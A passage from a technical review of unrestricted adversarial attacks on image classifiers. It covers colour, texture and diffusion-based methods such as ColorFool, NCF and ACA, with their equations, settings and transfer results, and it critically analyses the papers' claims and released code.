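The attack searches at random and uses only the classifier's predictions. In each of up to 1,000 trials, it picks a hue shift from the whole colour wheel and a saturation shift from a range that starts at zero and slowly widens, since very grey or very vivid pictures look less natural. It stops at the first image that fools the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the first trial, which changes only the hue, succeeded for more than 14% of images. The full search reduced the accuracy of a VGG16 classifier from 93.6% to 5.7%, and that of a classifier adversarially trained against pixel noise from 87.3% to 8.4%. A classifier that Hosseini and Poovendran trained on colour-shifted images kept an accuracy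 of 69.1%.

People can usually still name the objects in these pictures, but Laidlaw and Feizi complain of green skies and purple grass. Keeping V fixed also doesn't guarantee that colours will look equally light after the change. Pure yellow and pure blue have the same V, although yellow looks far lighter, so a hue shift can alter the apparent pattern of light and dark.

With only two numbers to adjust, SAE is also poor at producing a particular wrong label. Hosseini and Poovendran succeeded 35.4% of the time on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels. Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, tested SAE on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, and succeeded 1.2% of the time.

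(The literature has several names for this attack. Fazlija and colleagues call it SemAdv and describe it as the first colour-based unrestricted attack. Others call it SemanticAdv, which is also the name of an unrelated attack on faces.)

Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019), in *ColorFool*, wrote more detailed rules to prevent strange colours. A segmentation model, which labels each region of a picture by what it shows, first divides the photograph into regions. The attack treats four kinds of region as sensitive: people, vegetation, sky and water. It works in the Lab colour space, where L is lightness, a runs from green to red, and b runs from blue to yellow. The lightness never changes. The rules for the other two coordinates are:

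- People keep their original colours.
- Vegetation must end up on the green side of a and the yellow side of b.
- Sky and water must end up on the green side of a and the blue side of b.
- Everything else may take any shift in a and b.

Shamsabadi and colleagues based the ranges on earlier colourisation research, in which people had recommended colours for objects in greyscale pictures. The attack picks colour shifts at random within these ranges. On trial n of N, it multiplies the shifts by n/N, so early trials make only small changes. It stops when the classifier's prediction changes. With ResNet-50 as the classifier, the attack succeeded on 91.7% of 3,000 ImageNet photographs and 95.9% of 3,000 photographs of private scenes.

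The short list of rules omits animals, food and vehicles, so a dog or a strawberry may turn any colour. The rules also don't protect a person whom the segmentation model misses.

The rules can also make a natural picture less natural. At full strength, the formula for sky shifts every pixel of an orange sunset from the red side of a to green and from the yellow side of b to blue. The formula for vegetation shifts red autumn leaves to the green side of a. These changes are smaller on early trials, when the attack applies only a fraction of the shift.

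### Colours and textures taken from photographs

Bhattad and colleagues replaced hand-written rules with a network that had learned what colours things usually have. Their colour attack, cAdv, keeps only the lightness of a photograph and passes it to an existing network trained to colour greyscale pictures. The network also accepts hints, which are samples of the original colour at particular positions. The attack adjusts the hints and their positions by gradient descent until the classifier gives the label the attacker chose.

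The first version of the attack adjusted the weights of the colourisation network itself. This was easier to optimise, but the colours were unrealistic because the attack altered what the network had learned about natural colours. When the chosen label was "golf cart", the whole picture took on a green tint. In another image, the grey road under a car turned blue, and the classifier labelled the car a tench, a kind of fish.

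Even with the network unchanged, Bhattad and colleagues had to choose which areas to protect from large colour changes. Roads are nearly always grey, but an umbrella could be any colour. For every pixel, the network gives a probability for each possible colour, and the entropy of those probabilities is low where the network is confident. The attack divides the image into eight clusters of similar colour, ranks them by average entropy, and takes 50 colour hints from the clusters with the lowest entropy. These hints keep those areas close to their original colours.

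Spreading the hints over more clusters makes the picture more realistic and its colours less varied. Bhattad and colleagues call this a trade-off, and they measured its effect on images crafted with ResNet-50:

| Clusters supplying hints | Misclassified after JPEG compression | Misclassified by ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.3% | 12.1% |
| 2 | 46.6% | 17.4% |
| 4 | 42.6% | 14.1% |
| 8 | 38.2% | 6.5% |

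The paper concludes that transfer and robustness to defences both decline as the attack uses more clusters. The JPEG results follow that pattern exactly. Transfer to ResNet-152 was lowest for the most restricted version, but the freest version came third of the four, so freedom and transfer are less closely related than the paper suggests.

More colour hints do not always make cAdv's images more realistic. With 500 hints, the colours were often unrealistic because the optimisation had to match all the hints while also fooling the classifier. Bhattad and colleagues also found blobs in which the colour changed but the lightness did not. In natural images most colour changes occur along edges, so they suspect that ImageNet classifiers were never trained on such blobs and that cAdv exploits this. If so, the attack works partly because its images depart from the natural-image statistics that were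 supposed to keep them realistic.

Bhattad and colleagues' texture attack, tAdv, takes texture from a single photograph and applies it to the victim image. A pretrained VGG19 network turns an image into maps of where visual features appear. Multiplying pairs of these maps position by position and summing the results gives a Gram matrix, which records which features occur together but not where. The attack changes the victim image's pixels to bring its Gram matrices closer to those of the texture source, and a small extra loss term pushes the classifier towards the chosen label. Bhattad and colleagues pair features from two adjacent layers rather than within one because this produced more natural pictures.

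A texture taken from a random photograph was clearly visible, and one from a random photograph of the target class was less so. The best source was the target-class photograph whose features were closest to those of the victim image.

Nothing limits how far tAdv can change the pixels, so it has to stop early, after one or three rounds of 14 small steps. Without careful control, the photograph starts to look like a painting. In its standard setting, tAdv produced the attacker's chosen label on 98.0% to 99.7% of images from ten ImageNet classes, depending on the classifier. Raising the weight on texture increased the success rate but made the change easier to see.

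*SemanticAdv* (Qiu and colleagues, 2019) changes named attributes, such as how far open a person's mouth is. The attack uses an image-editing network that takes a face and a list of attributes. It mixes the network's internal features for the original face with those for the edited one, and searches for a mixture that fools the target. This worked better than mixing the attribute values themselves. The attack fooled a real face-verification platform 67.7% of the time without sending any queries. The editing network makes the results realistic, but the attacker can only change attributes that the network has learned to control. The paper mainly covers faces, with an extension to street scenes.

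Natural Color Fool (NCF), the attack of Yuan and colleagues, takes its colours from ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which annotators have marked what each region shows. For each of 150 kinds of object or surface, Yuan and colleagues grouped the colours in these photographs into 20 sets and kept one typical colour distribution from each. To attack an image, they:

1. Divide it into regions with a segmentation model.
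2. Draw a random distribution from the library for each kind of region.
3. Combine these distributions in proportion to the area of each region, which gives a target distribution for the whole image.
4. Recolour the image to match the target.
5. Repeat with 50 random targets and keep the version that raises the surrogate's loss most.

The recolouring formula is x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H, where x is the colour of a pixel, μ and μ_H are the average colours of the original and the target, and T is a 3 by 3 matrix. Yuan and colleagues choose T so that the spread of colours around the average also matches the target's. They then use the surrogate's gradients to adjust T, changing each entry by at most 0.2. They run the procedure ten times and keep the best result.

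With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, NCF fooled VGG-19 on 72.1% of images, compared with 46.9% for SAE, 40.8% for cAdv, 39.9% for ReColorAdv and 27.8% for ColorFool. Across all the surrogates and targets tested, NCF averaged 54.5%, at least 15 percentage points above every competing attack. These figures include images that the target would have misclassified without an attack.

The library does less to keep colours realistic than its design suggests. Every colour in it comes from a real scene, but the attack draws the distributions independently, so it can combine an evening sky with grass seen at noon. More importantly, the attack applies the same T to every pixel. This gives the whole image roughly the right average and spread of colours, but it doesn't guarantee that the grass receives the colours drawn for grass. Adjusting T later moves the image's colours further from those in the library.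 Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that 20 distributions per class may be too few to cover the full range of colours.

### Why colour became the usual choice

Chen and colleagues describe a progression from shape to texture to colour. In their account, texture attacks gave unnatural results and transferred poorly, and researchers then found that colour changes look more natural. Publication did not strictly follow this order, since the colour attack SAE appeared a year before the texture attack tAdv, and tAdv was introduced in the same paper as the colour attack cAdv. Six of the eight earlier attacks in Chen and colleagues' experiments change only colour.

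Several researchers agree that colour changes look more natural. Yuan and colleagues say that people are less likely to notice an alteration when groups of pixels change together. *ALA* makes a similar point about uniform changes and regards attacks that rotate or shift the whole picture as too suspicious. Colour changes also have an advantage when the viewer has never seen the original, because a wall or an umbrella could plausibly be many colours, whereas brushstrokes on a dog's fur look wrong in any photograph.

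The evidence on transfer is less one-sided. Bhattad and colleagues crafted images on each of three classifiers and tested them on the other two. Averaged over the six pairs, the colour attack cAdv fooled the second classifier 26.1% of the time, and the texture attack tAdv 26.3%. The shape attack stAdv did much worse, and its images made on ResNet-50 fooled the other two classifiers only 5.2% and 8.9% of the time. In Chen and colleagues' later tests, the colour attacks SAE, NCF and usually cAdv transferred better than tAdv, but ReColorAdv, ColorFool and ACE, which also change colour, mostly did not. The reputation of colour attacks for transferring well therefore comes from only some of them.

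Shape attacks had little chance to build a reputation for transferring to other classifiers. Xiao et al. and Alaifari et al. both assumed an attacker with full access to the classifier, and their methods search for the smallest deformation that will fool it. An image deformed only just enough to fool one classifier may well fail to fool another.

Colour attacks also tend to survive image processing. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute this to spatial frequency. Recolouring changes large areas evenly, while pixel noise varies from one pixel to the next, and JPEG compression and median filters mostly remove such fine variation. Bhattad and colleagues found cAdv more robust than tAdv to JPEG compression, at 42.6% against 32.9%. When each colour channel was reduced to 4 bits, tAdv did better, at 62.8% against 38.4%.

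### Were the choices too subjective?

Chen and colleagues complain of subjective choices and minor changes, particularly in ColorFool, which relies on human intuition, and NCF, which relies on one dataset. Yuan and colleagues had made much the same complaint the year before. They criticised ReColorAdv for its small range and cAdv for leaving some areas unchanged, and said that ColorFool's division between sensitive and other regions varies from person to person.

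The description "subjective" fits ColorFool best, since its designers picked the four sensitive categories themselves. cAdv is harder to call subjective because a network's confidence determines which areas it protects, and so is NCF because its colours come from thousands of photographs. Their designers' judgement went into settings such as eight clusters, 50 hints or 20 distributions per class. Chen and colleagues' own attack needs settings too, including the limit of 0.1 on changes to the latent. Every attack probably involves some human choices, and it is more useful to ask how much those choices limit the attack.

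For ColorFool they cost very little. Shamsabadi and colleagues also ran a version without the rules for sensitive regions, and compared both with SAE on ImageNet. They crafted all the images on ResNet-50 and counted an attack as successful if the classifier no longer gave the answer it had given for the original photograph:

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | ResNet-18 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
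| SAE | 88.9% | 54.0% | 76.9% |
| ColorFool without region rules | 94.8% | 36.2% | 60.8% |
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 34.8% | 59.2% |

Dropping ColorFool's rules gained about three points on the surrogate and one and a half on the other classifiers. SAE transferred far better than ColorFool with or without the rules. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute this to SAE's large changes across the whole image, including regions where people are sensitive to changes. But ColorFool without its rules can change those regions too, and it still transferred 16 to 18 points worse than SAE.

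The size of the change is a more likely explanation. ColorFool starts with faint shifts and stops as soon as the surrogate misclassifies the image, so it tends to find a change that is barely large enough, while SAE draws its hue shift from the whole colour wheel even on the first trial. Nobody has isolated this difference in an experiment, and the two attacks also use different colour spaces.

Yuan and colleagues provide better evidence that restraint makes attacks less successful. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, they removed the colour library from NCF, which limited the attack to colours near the original ones. Success fell from 57.6% to 18.6% against VGG-19, and from 47.6% to 14.2% against ResNet-50. When they instead kept the library but removed the gradient search and the restarts, NCF still reached 42.2% and 33.0%. Its transfer therefore came mostly from being able to make large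 colour changes, and less from optimisation. SAE, which uses two random numbers, did slightly better than NCF without the search and restarts, at 45.8% and 36.5%.

These experiments suggest that transfer depends more on how much an attack may change the colours than on whether its designers' choices were subjective. SAE relies on a broad human judgement about shape and colour and allows very large changes, while ReColorAdv sets a precise numerical limit in a colour space built to match human perception and allows only small ones. Chen and colleagues' complaint about minor modifications is better supported than their complaint about subjectivity, although the complaint about minor modifications doesn't apply to SAE or NCF, the two attacks that recolour whole images most drastically.

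The experiments also don't show whether changing several attributes together helps. Laidlaw and Feizi combined recolouring with moving pixels and adding noise, but tested the combinations only on the classifiers they were attacking, so they did not measure transfer.

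## An attack that moves an image inside a diffusion model

The Adversarial Content Attack (ACA) of Chen and colleagues finds the noise from which Stable Diffusion reproduces a photograph, alters that noise slightly, and runs the model again to get a new picture. It doesn't pick an attribute to change in advance, and a small change to the noise can affect colour, texture and shape together. In one of their examples, the attack changed the colour of the sky and the texture of a hot air balloon. In another, it changed the shape and colour of a strawberry.

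### Finding the noise behind a photograph

The attack first uses BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, to generate a detailed description of the photograph. The code that Chen and colleagues released doesn't give BLIP-2 the correct label, so the caption for a goldfinch might mention only a small bird on a branch. The rest of the attack uses this caption as its text prompt.

The program then resizes the photograph to 512 by 512 pixels, encodes it as a latent z₀, and runs DDIM sampling backwards for 50 steps until little but noise remains. Each backward step is

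zₜ₊₁ = √(αₜ₊₁/αₜ) · zₜ + √αₜ₊₁ · (√(1/αₜ₊₁ − 1) − √(1/αₜ − 1)) · ε(zₜ, t, C)

where C is the caption in numerical form and ε(zₜ, t, C) is the network's estimate of the noise in zₜ. The first term shrinks the latent a little, and the second adds more of the estimated noise.

To make ordinary denoising recover the photograph, the attack then tunes the null-text embedding ∅ₜ at each step, making up to ten adjustments to minimise

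‖z*ₜ₋₁ − zₜ₋₁(z̄ₜ, t, C, ∅ₜ)‖²

Here z*ₜ₋₁ is the latent recorded as the image is turned into noise, and the other term is the latent that denoising produces.

Inversion accounts for very few of the errors that the full attack causes. Ten classifiers misclassified an average of 7.36% of the photographs reproduced by inversion, compared with 6.83% of the originals.

This accuracy complicates the manifold argument. The starting noise has 16,384 values, while the tuned embeddings have nearly three million (77 × 768 for each of 50 steps). These embeddings no longer represent an empty prompt or any other text. ACA therefore searches the outputs of a model adjusted to fit one photograph, so the realism of Stable Diffusion's ordinary outputs is only indirect evidence that ACA's will look real.

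### Raising the classifier's loss

Chen and colleagues keep the caption fixed because it carries the meaning of the picture, and the tuned embeddings fixed because they maintain its quality. They change only the starting noise z_T, by adding a perturbation δ:

max over δ of L(F(z̄₀), y, z₀), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ κ, z̄₀ = Ω(z_T + δ, T, C, {∅ₜ}), and "z̄₀ is natural"

Ω stands for all 50 denoising steps, and z̄₀ is the finished latent. The formula leaves out the decoder that turns this latent into a picture. The algorithm never checks the last condition and instead relies on the diffusion model, the limit κ and a distance penalty to keep the picture natural.

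The loss has two parts:

L = L_ce(F(z̄₀), y) − β · L_mse(z̄₀, z₀)

The cross-entropy L_ce rises as the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. L_mse is the mean squared difference between the new image and the original, so subtracting it discourages large departures from the photograph. The published settings are:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Diffusion model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
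| Diffusion steps, T | 50 |
| Prompt exaggeration | 7.5 |
| Adjustments to each null-text embedding | 10 |
| Attack iterations | 10 |
| Limit on each noise value, κ | 0.1 |
| Step size, η | 0.04 |
| Penalty weight, β | 0.1 |
| Momentum factor, μ | 1 |

On each attack iteration, the program denoises the current noise, shows the result to the surrogate classifier, and computes the gradient ∇L. It then applies two updates:

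gₖ = μ · gₖ₋₁ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

δₖ = Π(δₖ₋₁ + η · sign(gₖ))

The first update scales the gradient so that its absolute values add up to 1, then adds it to the momentum g. With μ = 1, the momentum is the sum of all the scaled gradients so far. The second update moves every noise value up or down by 0.04, depending on the sign of its momentum, and Π clips the total change to between −0.1 and 0.1.

Suppose the scaled gradients for one noise value are in the ratio 3, 1 and −2 over three iterations. The running totals are 3, 4 and 2, all positive, so the value moves to 0.04, then 0.08, and then the limit of 0.1 above its starting point. Without momentum, the third iteration would have moved it back to 0.04 above. A value whose running total keeps the same sign reaches the limit on the third of the ten iterations and stays there.

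ACA's released program completes all ten iterations, even if an earlier one fools the surrogate, and keeps the last version that did. ColorFool stops at its first success. Continuing past that point may help ACA's images fool other classifiers, whether or not the images lie on a manifold of natural images.

The penalty in the code also differs from the one in the paper. The code scales the pixel values for the classifier, then computes 0.1 times the L2 distance between the images, without squaring it or averaging over the pixels. Suppose each of the 150,528 scaled values differs from the original by 0.5. The paper's formula, applied to the same values, gives a penalty of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, and the code gives 0.1 × 194 = 19.4. The search depends on the gradient of the penalty, which in this example is about 390 times as large in the code. If the published experiments used this code, the attack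 pulled images back towards the originals much harder than the paper suggests.

### The skip gradient

To change the noise effectively, the attack needs to know how each noise value affects the loss. The chain rule gives this as a product:

∇L = ∂L/∂z̄₀ · ∂z̄₀/∂z₁ · ∂z₁/∂z₂ · … · ∂z_T₋₁/∂z_T

The first factor describes how the loss depends on the finished latent, and each of the others describes how the output of one denoising step depends on its input. Computing them all in the usual way requires storing the network's internal values for all 50 steps, which takes more memory than the graphics processor has.

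Chen and colleagues replace everything after the first factor with a constant, a shortcut they call the skip gradient. They rearrange the formula for adding noise to a clean latent so that it gives z₀:

z₀ = zₜ/√αₜ − √((1−αₜ)/αₜ) · ε

If ε stays the same when zₜ changes, the derivative of z₀ with respect to zₜ is 1/√αₜ. At Stable Diffusion's last timestep, t = 1000, √αₜ is about 0.0686, so the derivative is about 14.58. The full gradient then becomes

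∇L ≈ 14.58 · ∂L/∂z̄₀

The number 14.58 has no effect on the attack. If h is the gradient at the finished latent, the first update divides 14.58h by 14.58‖h‖₁, which leaves h/‖h‖₁. Any other positive constant would also cancel, and the released code doesn't include one. The code runs the 50 denoising steps without tracking gradients, then computes the gradient from the classifier back through the decoder to the finished latent. In effect, ACA computes a change to the finished latent that would raise the loss, and applies that change to the noise that produced the latent.

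This ignores how the network responds to a change in the noise. A denoising step has the form

zₜ₋₁ = √(αₜ₋₁/αₜ) · zₜ + cₜ · ε̃(zₜ)

where ε̃ is the noise estimate after exaggerating the prompt and cₜ is a fixed number for each step. The derivative has two parts, √(αₜ₋₁/αₜ) and cₜ times the derivative of ε̃. Without the second part, the product over all 50 steps collapses, because each α cancels against the next, and what remains is about 1/√α_T, or 14.58 again. The skip gradient is therefore the exact answer for a network that gives the same noise estimates whatever latent it receives.

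A real denoiser doesn't behave like that. Suppose each image were a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best estimate of the noise in zₜ would be √(1−αₜ) · zₜ, and with small enough steps, denoising would return the number it started from. Raising the starting noise by 0.1 would therefore raise the result by 0.1, but the skip gradient predicts an increase of 1.458. This error is harmless because the constant cancels.

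Errors in the skip gradient's direction do not cancel. Suppose a small increase in one noise value raises the matching value in the finished latent by 0.2 times that amount and lowers a neighbouring value by 0.9 times that amount. Suppose also that the loss rises with both finished values, at rates of 0.3 and 0.5. The true effect on the loss is 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.39, so the attacker should lower the noise value. The skip gradient counts only the matching value, so an attacker who follows it raises the noise value instead. Such interactions are likely because a diffusion network combines information from across the whole picture, though their size in ACA is unknown.

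The approximation is still good enough for ACA to fool most surrogates most of the time. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (2023) uses the same shortcut in an attack that passes an image through several denoising steps, and reports that success stayed high while computing time fell by 50% and memory use by 75%. That attack changes the image before a diffusion model adds some noise to it and then removes the noise, so the model's input and output should be more alike than ACA's starting noise and finished latent.

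Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SCA*, report less favourable results for the skip gradient, which they call overly simplistic. They compare it with a gradient-free estimate that nudges the noise in random directions, denoises each version, and infers the gradient from how the outputs change. With the skip gradient, their attack fooled the surrogate, the vision transformer ViT-B, on 59.6% of images and four other classifiers on an average of 23.5%. The random estimate raised these figures to 89.0% and 56.7%. However, their attack uses a different sampler with only 10 to 20 steps, which they say magnifies the skip gradient's error. ACA fooled the same surrogate on 87.7% of images with the skip gradient, so the approximation seems to do much less damage in the sampler Chen and colleagues designed it for.

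In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025), Jiang, Chen and colleagues, who include several of ACA's designers, tried computing the gradient through every step. They saved memory with gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate values and recomputes the rest when needed. This version of their attack transferred 11.9 percentage points better on average than the version with the skip gradient.

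The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient, because the checkpointing version used 10 diffusion steps and the other used 50. Jiang and colleagues also found that the checkpointing version succeeded less often with more than 10 steps, which they attribute to bias from very long chains of gradients. An exact gradient through all 50 steps of ACA might therefore help by less than 11.9 points, or not at all.

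### Keeping pixel values in range

Changing the noise can make the decoder produce pixel values below 0 or above 1, which no image file can store. Chen and colleagues pass every pixel value x through a boundary function before the classifier sees it. The formula in their paper contains a mistake. For x above 1 it gives tanh(1000(x−1))/10001, which would turn an over-bright value of 1.2 into about 0.0001, nearly black. The released code has the version they must have intended:

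- For x below 0, ϱ(x) = tanh(1000x)/10000.
- For x from 0 to 1, ϱ(x) = x.
- For x above 1, ϱ(x) = (tanh(1000(x−1)) + 10000)/10001.

The function turns 1.2 into 1 and −0.2 into −0.0001, and a final clipping step removes the tiny negative remainder.

Clipping every value to between 0 and 1 would give almost the same picture as the boundary function, but the gradient would be zero outside the range, so the attack would get no information from those pixels. The boundary function keeps a small gradient only very close to the range. Its slope is about 0.1 just above 1 and falls to about 0.00002 by 1.005, so for most out-of-range pixels it works like ordinary clipping.

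Chen and colleagues crafted images on ViT-B with three versions of the attack. Adding momentum to the basic version improved transfer significantly, and adding the boundary function improved it further. The boundary function probably helps because it means the surrogate is tested on images that a file can store. Without it, the search can rely on out-of-range pixel values that are lost when the image is saved.

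Momentum is also a standard way to improve the transfer of pixel-limited attacks, so neither component depends on the idea of a natural-image manifold. The ablation does not show how much of ACA's transfer comes from searching inside a diffusion model and how much comes from the optimiser.

### Time and control

ACA takes 125.33 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100 data-centre processor, with the small MobileNet-V2 classifier as the surrogate. Finding the noise and embeddings takes 60 seconds, and the attack takes the other 65.33. On the same hardware, Natural Color Fool (NCF), which draws on a library of colours, takes 10.45 seconds, and SAE takes 8.80. Attacking 1,000 images would take about 35 hours with ACA and about three with NCF.

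Running the diffusion model takes most of the time. Ten attack iterations and a final pass to produce the picture, at 50 steps each, come to 550 denoising steps. Each step needs two noise estimates, one with the caption and one with the tuned embedding. To try the same photograph against another surrogate, an attacker can save the noise and embeddings and repeat only the second stage.

Chen and colleagues suggest that faster samplers could cut the number of steps at least twentyfold and bring the time per image close to 6 seconds. Pan and colleagues have since reached 9.85 seconds, but they replaced the skip gradient as well as the sampler. Their results suggest that cutting the number of steps alone would make the attack faster but less successful.

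Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ACA doesn't allow fine-grained editing. This limitation matters more than speed to an attacker who needs a particular result. The attacker can't choose to change the sky and leave the balloon alone, which ColorFool's region rules or a hand-drawn mask would allow. ACA may change every value of the noise, and the optimiser and the diffusion model determine how the picture changes.

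They also concede that the main object sometimes changes. They suspect poor captions are the cause, and a caption that leaves out the object does little to help the model preserve it. Even an accurate caption can be too general, since "a small bird on a branch" fits many species. Pan and colleagues show a different failure in an earlier diffusion attack, which removed the woman from a photograph of her sitting in a sled.

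### How unrestricted the attack is

Unlike SAE and NCF, ACA can combine attributes. But it limits the noise and penalizes distance from the original, so it resembles the pixel-limited attacks more than one would expect of an "unrestricted" attack. Its update rule, with signs, a step size and clipping, is much like theirs but applies to noise instead of pixels.

The limit of 0.1 is small relative to the starting noise, which typically has a standard deviation of 1. If all 16,384 values moved by the full 0.1, the change would have an L2 length of 12.8, compared with about 128 for the noise. Chen and colleagues assume that such a small change keeps the content of the picture consistent.

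That assumption is doubtful, because a tight limit on the noise only loosely limits changes to the picture. Pan and colleagues found that even small changes to the latent can alter the final image significantly. They partly blame inversion, which only approximately recovers the noise behind a photograph. Jiang and colleagues report that slight perturbations can severely alter an image's meaning, and say that ACA disrupts the structure of the original.

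The same limit on latent changes can also have different effects in different models. Jiang and colleagues allow each noise value to change by up to 0.4, four times ACA's limit, but first train a small set of extra weights to make the diffusion model reproduce the photograph more reliably. In their examples, the adjusted model kept the picture recognisable under noise that made the ordinary model's output unrecognisable. An attack with a larger latent limit can therefore produce pictures closer to the original, so the limit is a poor measure of freedom when comparing attacks.

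The distance penalty also restricts the attack, because it measures closeness to the original image rather than photorealism. It penalises even a convincing change of colour. Chen and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for making only minor changes, but their own objective also favours minor changes.

It is unclear how much the penalty matters in practice. Pan and colleagues say that it makes the optimisation harder and does very little to preserve meaning, perhaps because numerical differences between pixels are a poor guide to content. They leave it out of their own attack. A weak effect would be unsurprising with the paper's averaged formula, but more surprising with the much stronger version in the released code.

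A more direct test of the trade-off would vary the latent limit or the penalty within one attack and measure both success and realism at each setting. Jiang and colleagues did part of this with a version of their attack that, like ACA, combines both aims in one objective. As they raised the weight on staying close to the original, the images became more similar to it by SSIM, a score that compares the local structure of two pictures, and fooled fewer classifiers. But SSIM does not measure photorealism, so the less similar images might have looked just as real.

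## Attacks compared on the same images and models

Chen and colleagues compared ACA with eight earlier attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They made adversarial images using one surrogate model, tested them on nine other classifiers, and repeated this with three more surrogates. Six of the ten classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. The other four are vision transformers, which divide the picture into patches and relate them to one another through self-attention.

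### ACA against the earlier attacks

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attacks fooled the classifiers on these percentages of images:

| Attack | Changes | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | MobileNet-V2 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B | Swin-B | Average of nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 7.0 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| ADef | shape | 55.7 | 15.5 | 7.7 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
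| ACE | colour | 99.1 | 32.8 | 9.4 | 13.1 | 6.1 | 14.6 |
| ColorFool | colour | 90.1 | 41.6 | 9.8 | 15.4 | 5.9 | 17.2 |
| ReColorAdv | colour | 96.4 | 40.6 | 17.7 | 18.8 | 12.9 | 23.7 |
| tAdv | texture | 99.0 | 43.4 | 27.0 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 26.0 |
| cAdv | colour | 97.2 | 44.2 | 25.3 | 30.6 | 19.3 | 32.0 |
| SAE | colour | 88.0 | 63.2 | 25.9 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 36.4 |
| NCF | colour | 91.4 | 71.2 | 33.6 | 36.8 | 19.8 | 41.9 |
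| ACA | all three | 88.3 | 69.3 | 61.6 | 52.9 | 51.9 | 59.5 |

Six of the eight earlier attacks beat ACA on the surrogate, so an attack that changes only one attribute can still fool the model it was made for. The difference is in how well the attacks transfer to other classifiers. ACE did best on the surrogate but second worst on the others. ADef barely raised the nine targets' error rate above the 6.8% they had on the photographs without any attack.

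The paper's abstract gives ACA's advantage as 13.3 to 50.4 percentage points. The upper figure is its lead over ADef with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but no pair of averages in the table differs by 13.3. ACA led NCF, the best earlier attack, by 14.1 points with MobileNet-V2 as the surrogate, 16.0 with MobileViT and 17.6 with ResNet-50. With ViT-B as the surrogate, the best earlier attack was SAE, and ACA led it by 22.5 points.

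These leads are too large to be chance, because a success rate near 60% on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about three points either way. But NCF's 1.9-point lead on MobileNet-V2 is best treated as a tie.

Passing the photographs through Stable Diffusion causes few of the errors. Inversion without an attack raised the average error only from 6.8% to 7.4%. The largest increase for any one classifier was 1.4 points, and EfficientNet-b7 did slightly better on the reproductions than on the originals.

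### Where the gap opens

ACA's advantage depends heavily on the target, so the overall average depends on which classifiers the researchers chose. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, NCF roughly matched ACA on MobileNet-V2 and on ResNet-152, a deeper version of the surrogate, where the rates were 60.5% and 61.7%. But on Swin-B, a vision transformer, ACA led by 32.1 points.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for ACA's success across architectures. One is that the natural-image manifold determines how well the images transfer, whatever the classifier's design. The other is that Stable Diffusion also contains self-attention, so it partly resembles the transformers.

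Self-attention can't explain the whole pattern, because ACA led NCF by more on two convolutional networks, Inception-v3 (28.0 points) and EfficientNet-b7 (27.9), than on the transformer ViT-B (16.1). ACA was also more successful against convolutional networks than against transformers, averaging 63.0% and 55.2%, though its success rate dropped much less than NCF's between the two groups.

The choice of surrogate mattered surprisingly little. ACA fooled the transformer PVT-v2 on 50.4% to 55.1% of images across the four surrogates Chen and colleagues used. Success rates alone can't distinguish between two explanations for this. ACA may find realistic images that are hard for classifiers in general, or it may change the subject of some pictures, so that the classifiers are right to give a new label.

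Moving the latent by the same amount in a random direction would be a useful extra control. The inversion test leaves the latent in place and ACA moves it with an optimiser, but the table has no row for random movement, so it can't show how many errors come from disturbing the picture and how many from the search. Jiang and colleagues show examples in which random noise in the latent visibly alters the reproduced image, though adversarial noise alters it more.

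### The 2026 re-run

In *IDATA*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind SCA, retested ACA alongside seven other attacks and their own IDATA attack. IDATA changes only the coarse structure of a diffusion latent. They used the same kind of 1,000-image ImageNet set and measured LPIPS as well as attack success. Their eleven classifiers include two MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolutional filters nor self-attention.

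The re-run largely confirms ACA's original results. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ACA fooled the surrogate on 88.0% of images and the ten other classifiers on an average of 60.5%. But the rival attacks did better than before. On the four targets that both studies tested (MobileNet-V2, Inception-v3, ViT-B and Swin-B), ACA's average lead over ReColorAdv fell from 36.4 points in the original study to 20.3 in the re-run, and its lead over cAdv fell from 29.1 to 21.7. The two studies clearly used different Inception-v3 models (one misclassified 4.8% of unaltered photographs and the other 19.5%), but the rivals also gained on the other three targets.

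DiffAttack, another diffusion attack, is designed to keep the image's layout. It transferred as well as ACA but changed the images far less, as measured by LPIPS. The comparison also includes two older pixel-limited attacks. DI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, and PI-FGSM spreads any change that exceeds the pixel limit to neighbouring pixels.

| Attack, crafted on ResNet-50 | LPIPS | VGG-19, MobileNet-V2 and Inception-v3 | Other seven targets | All ten targets |
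|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv | 0.154 | 56.4% | 32.1% | 39.4% |
| cAdv | 0.156 | 50.8% | 36.6% | 40.9% |
| DI-FGSM | 0.143 | 72.3% | 26.8% | 40.5% |
| PI-FGSM | 0.136 | 75.6% | 37.1% | 48.7% |
| DiffAttack | 0.137 | 73.9% | 55.3% | 60.9% |
| ACA | 0.378 | 69.5% | 56.6% | 60.5% |

DiffAttack beat both colour attacks by about 20 points at a slightly lower LPIPS. A larger visible change therefore can't explain its advantage, at least as LPIPS measures change. (How well that score tracks human judgement is a separate question.)

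DiffAttack's advantage over the pixel attacks comes entirely from the newer or less similar classifiers. PI-FGSM matched DiffAttack on the three older convolutional networks but was 18 points behind on the other seven classifiers. Those seven include ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network that PI-FGSM fooled on 27.5% of images and DiffAttack on 59.0%, so the split is not simply between convolutional networks and transformers.

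The choice of surrogate also changes how much the diffusion attacks gain:

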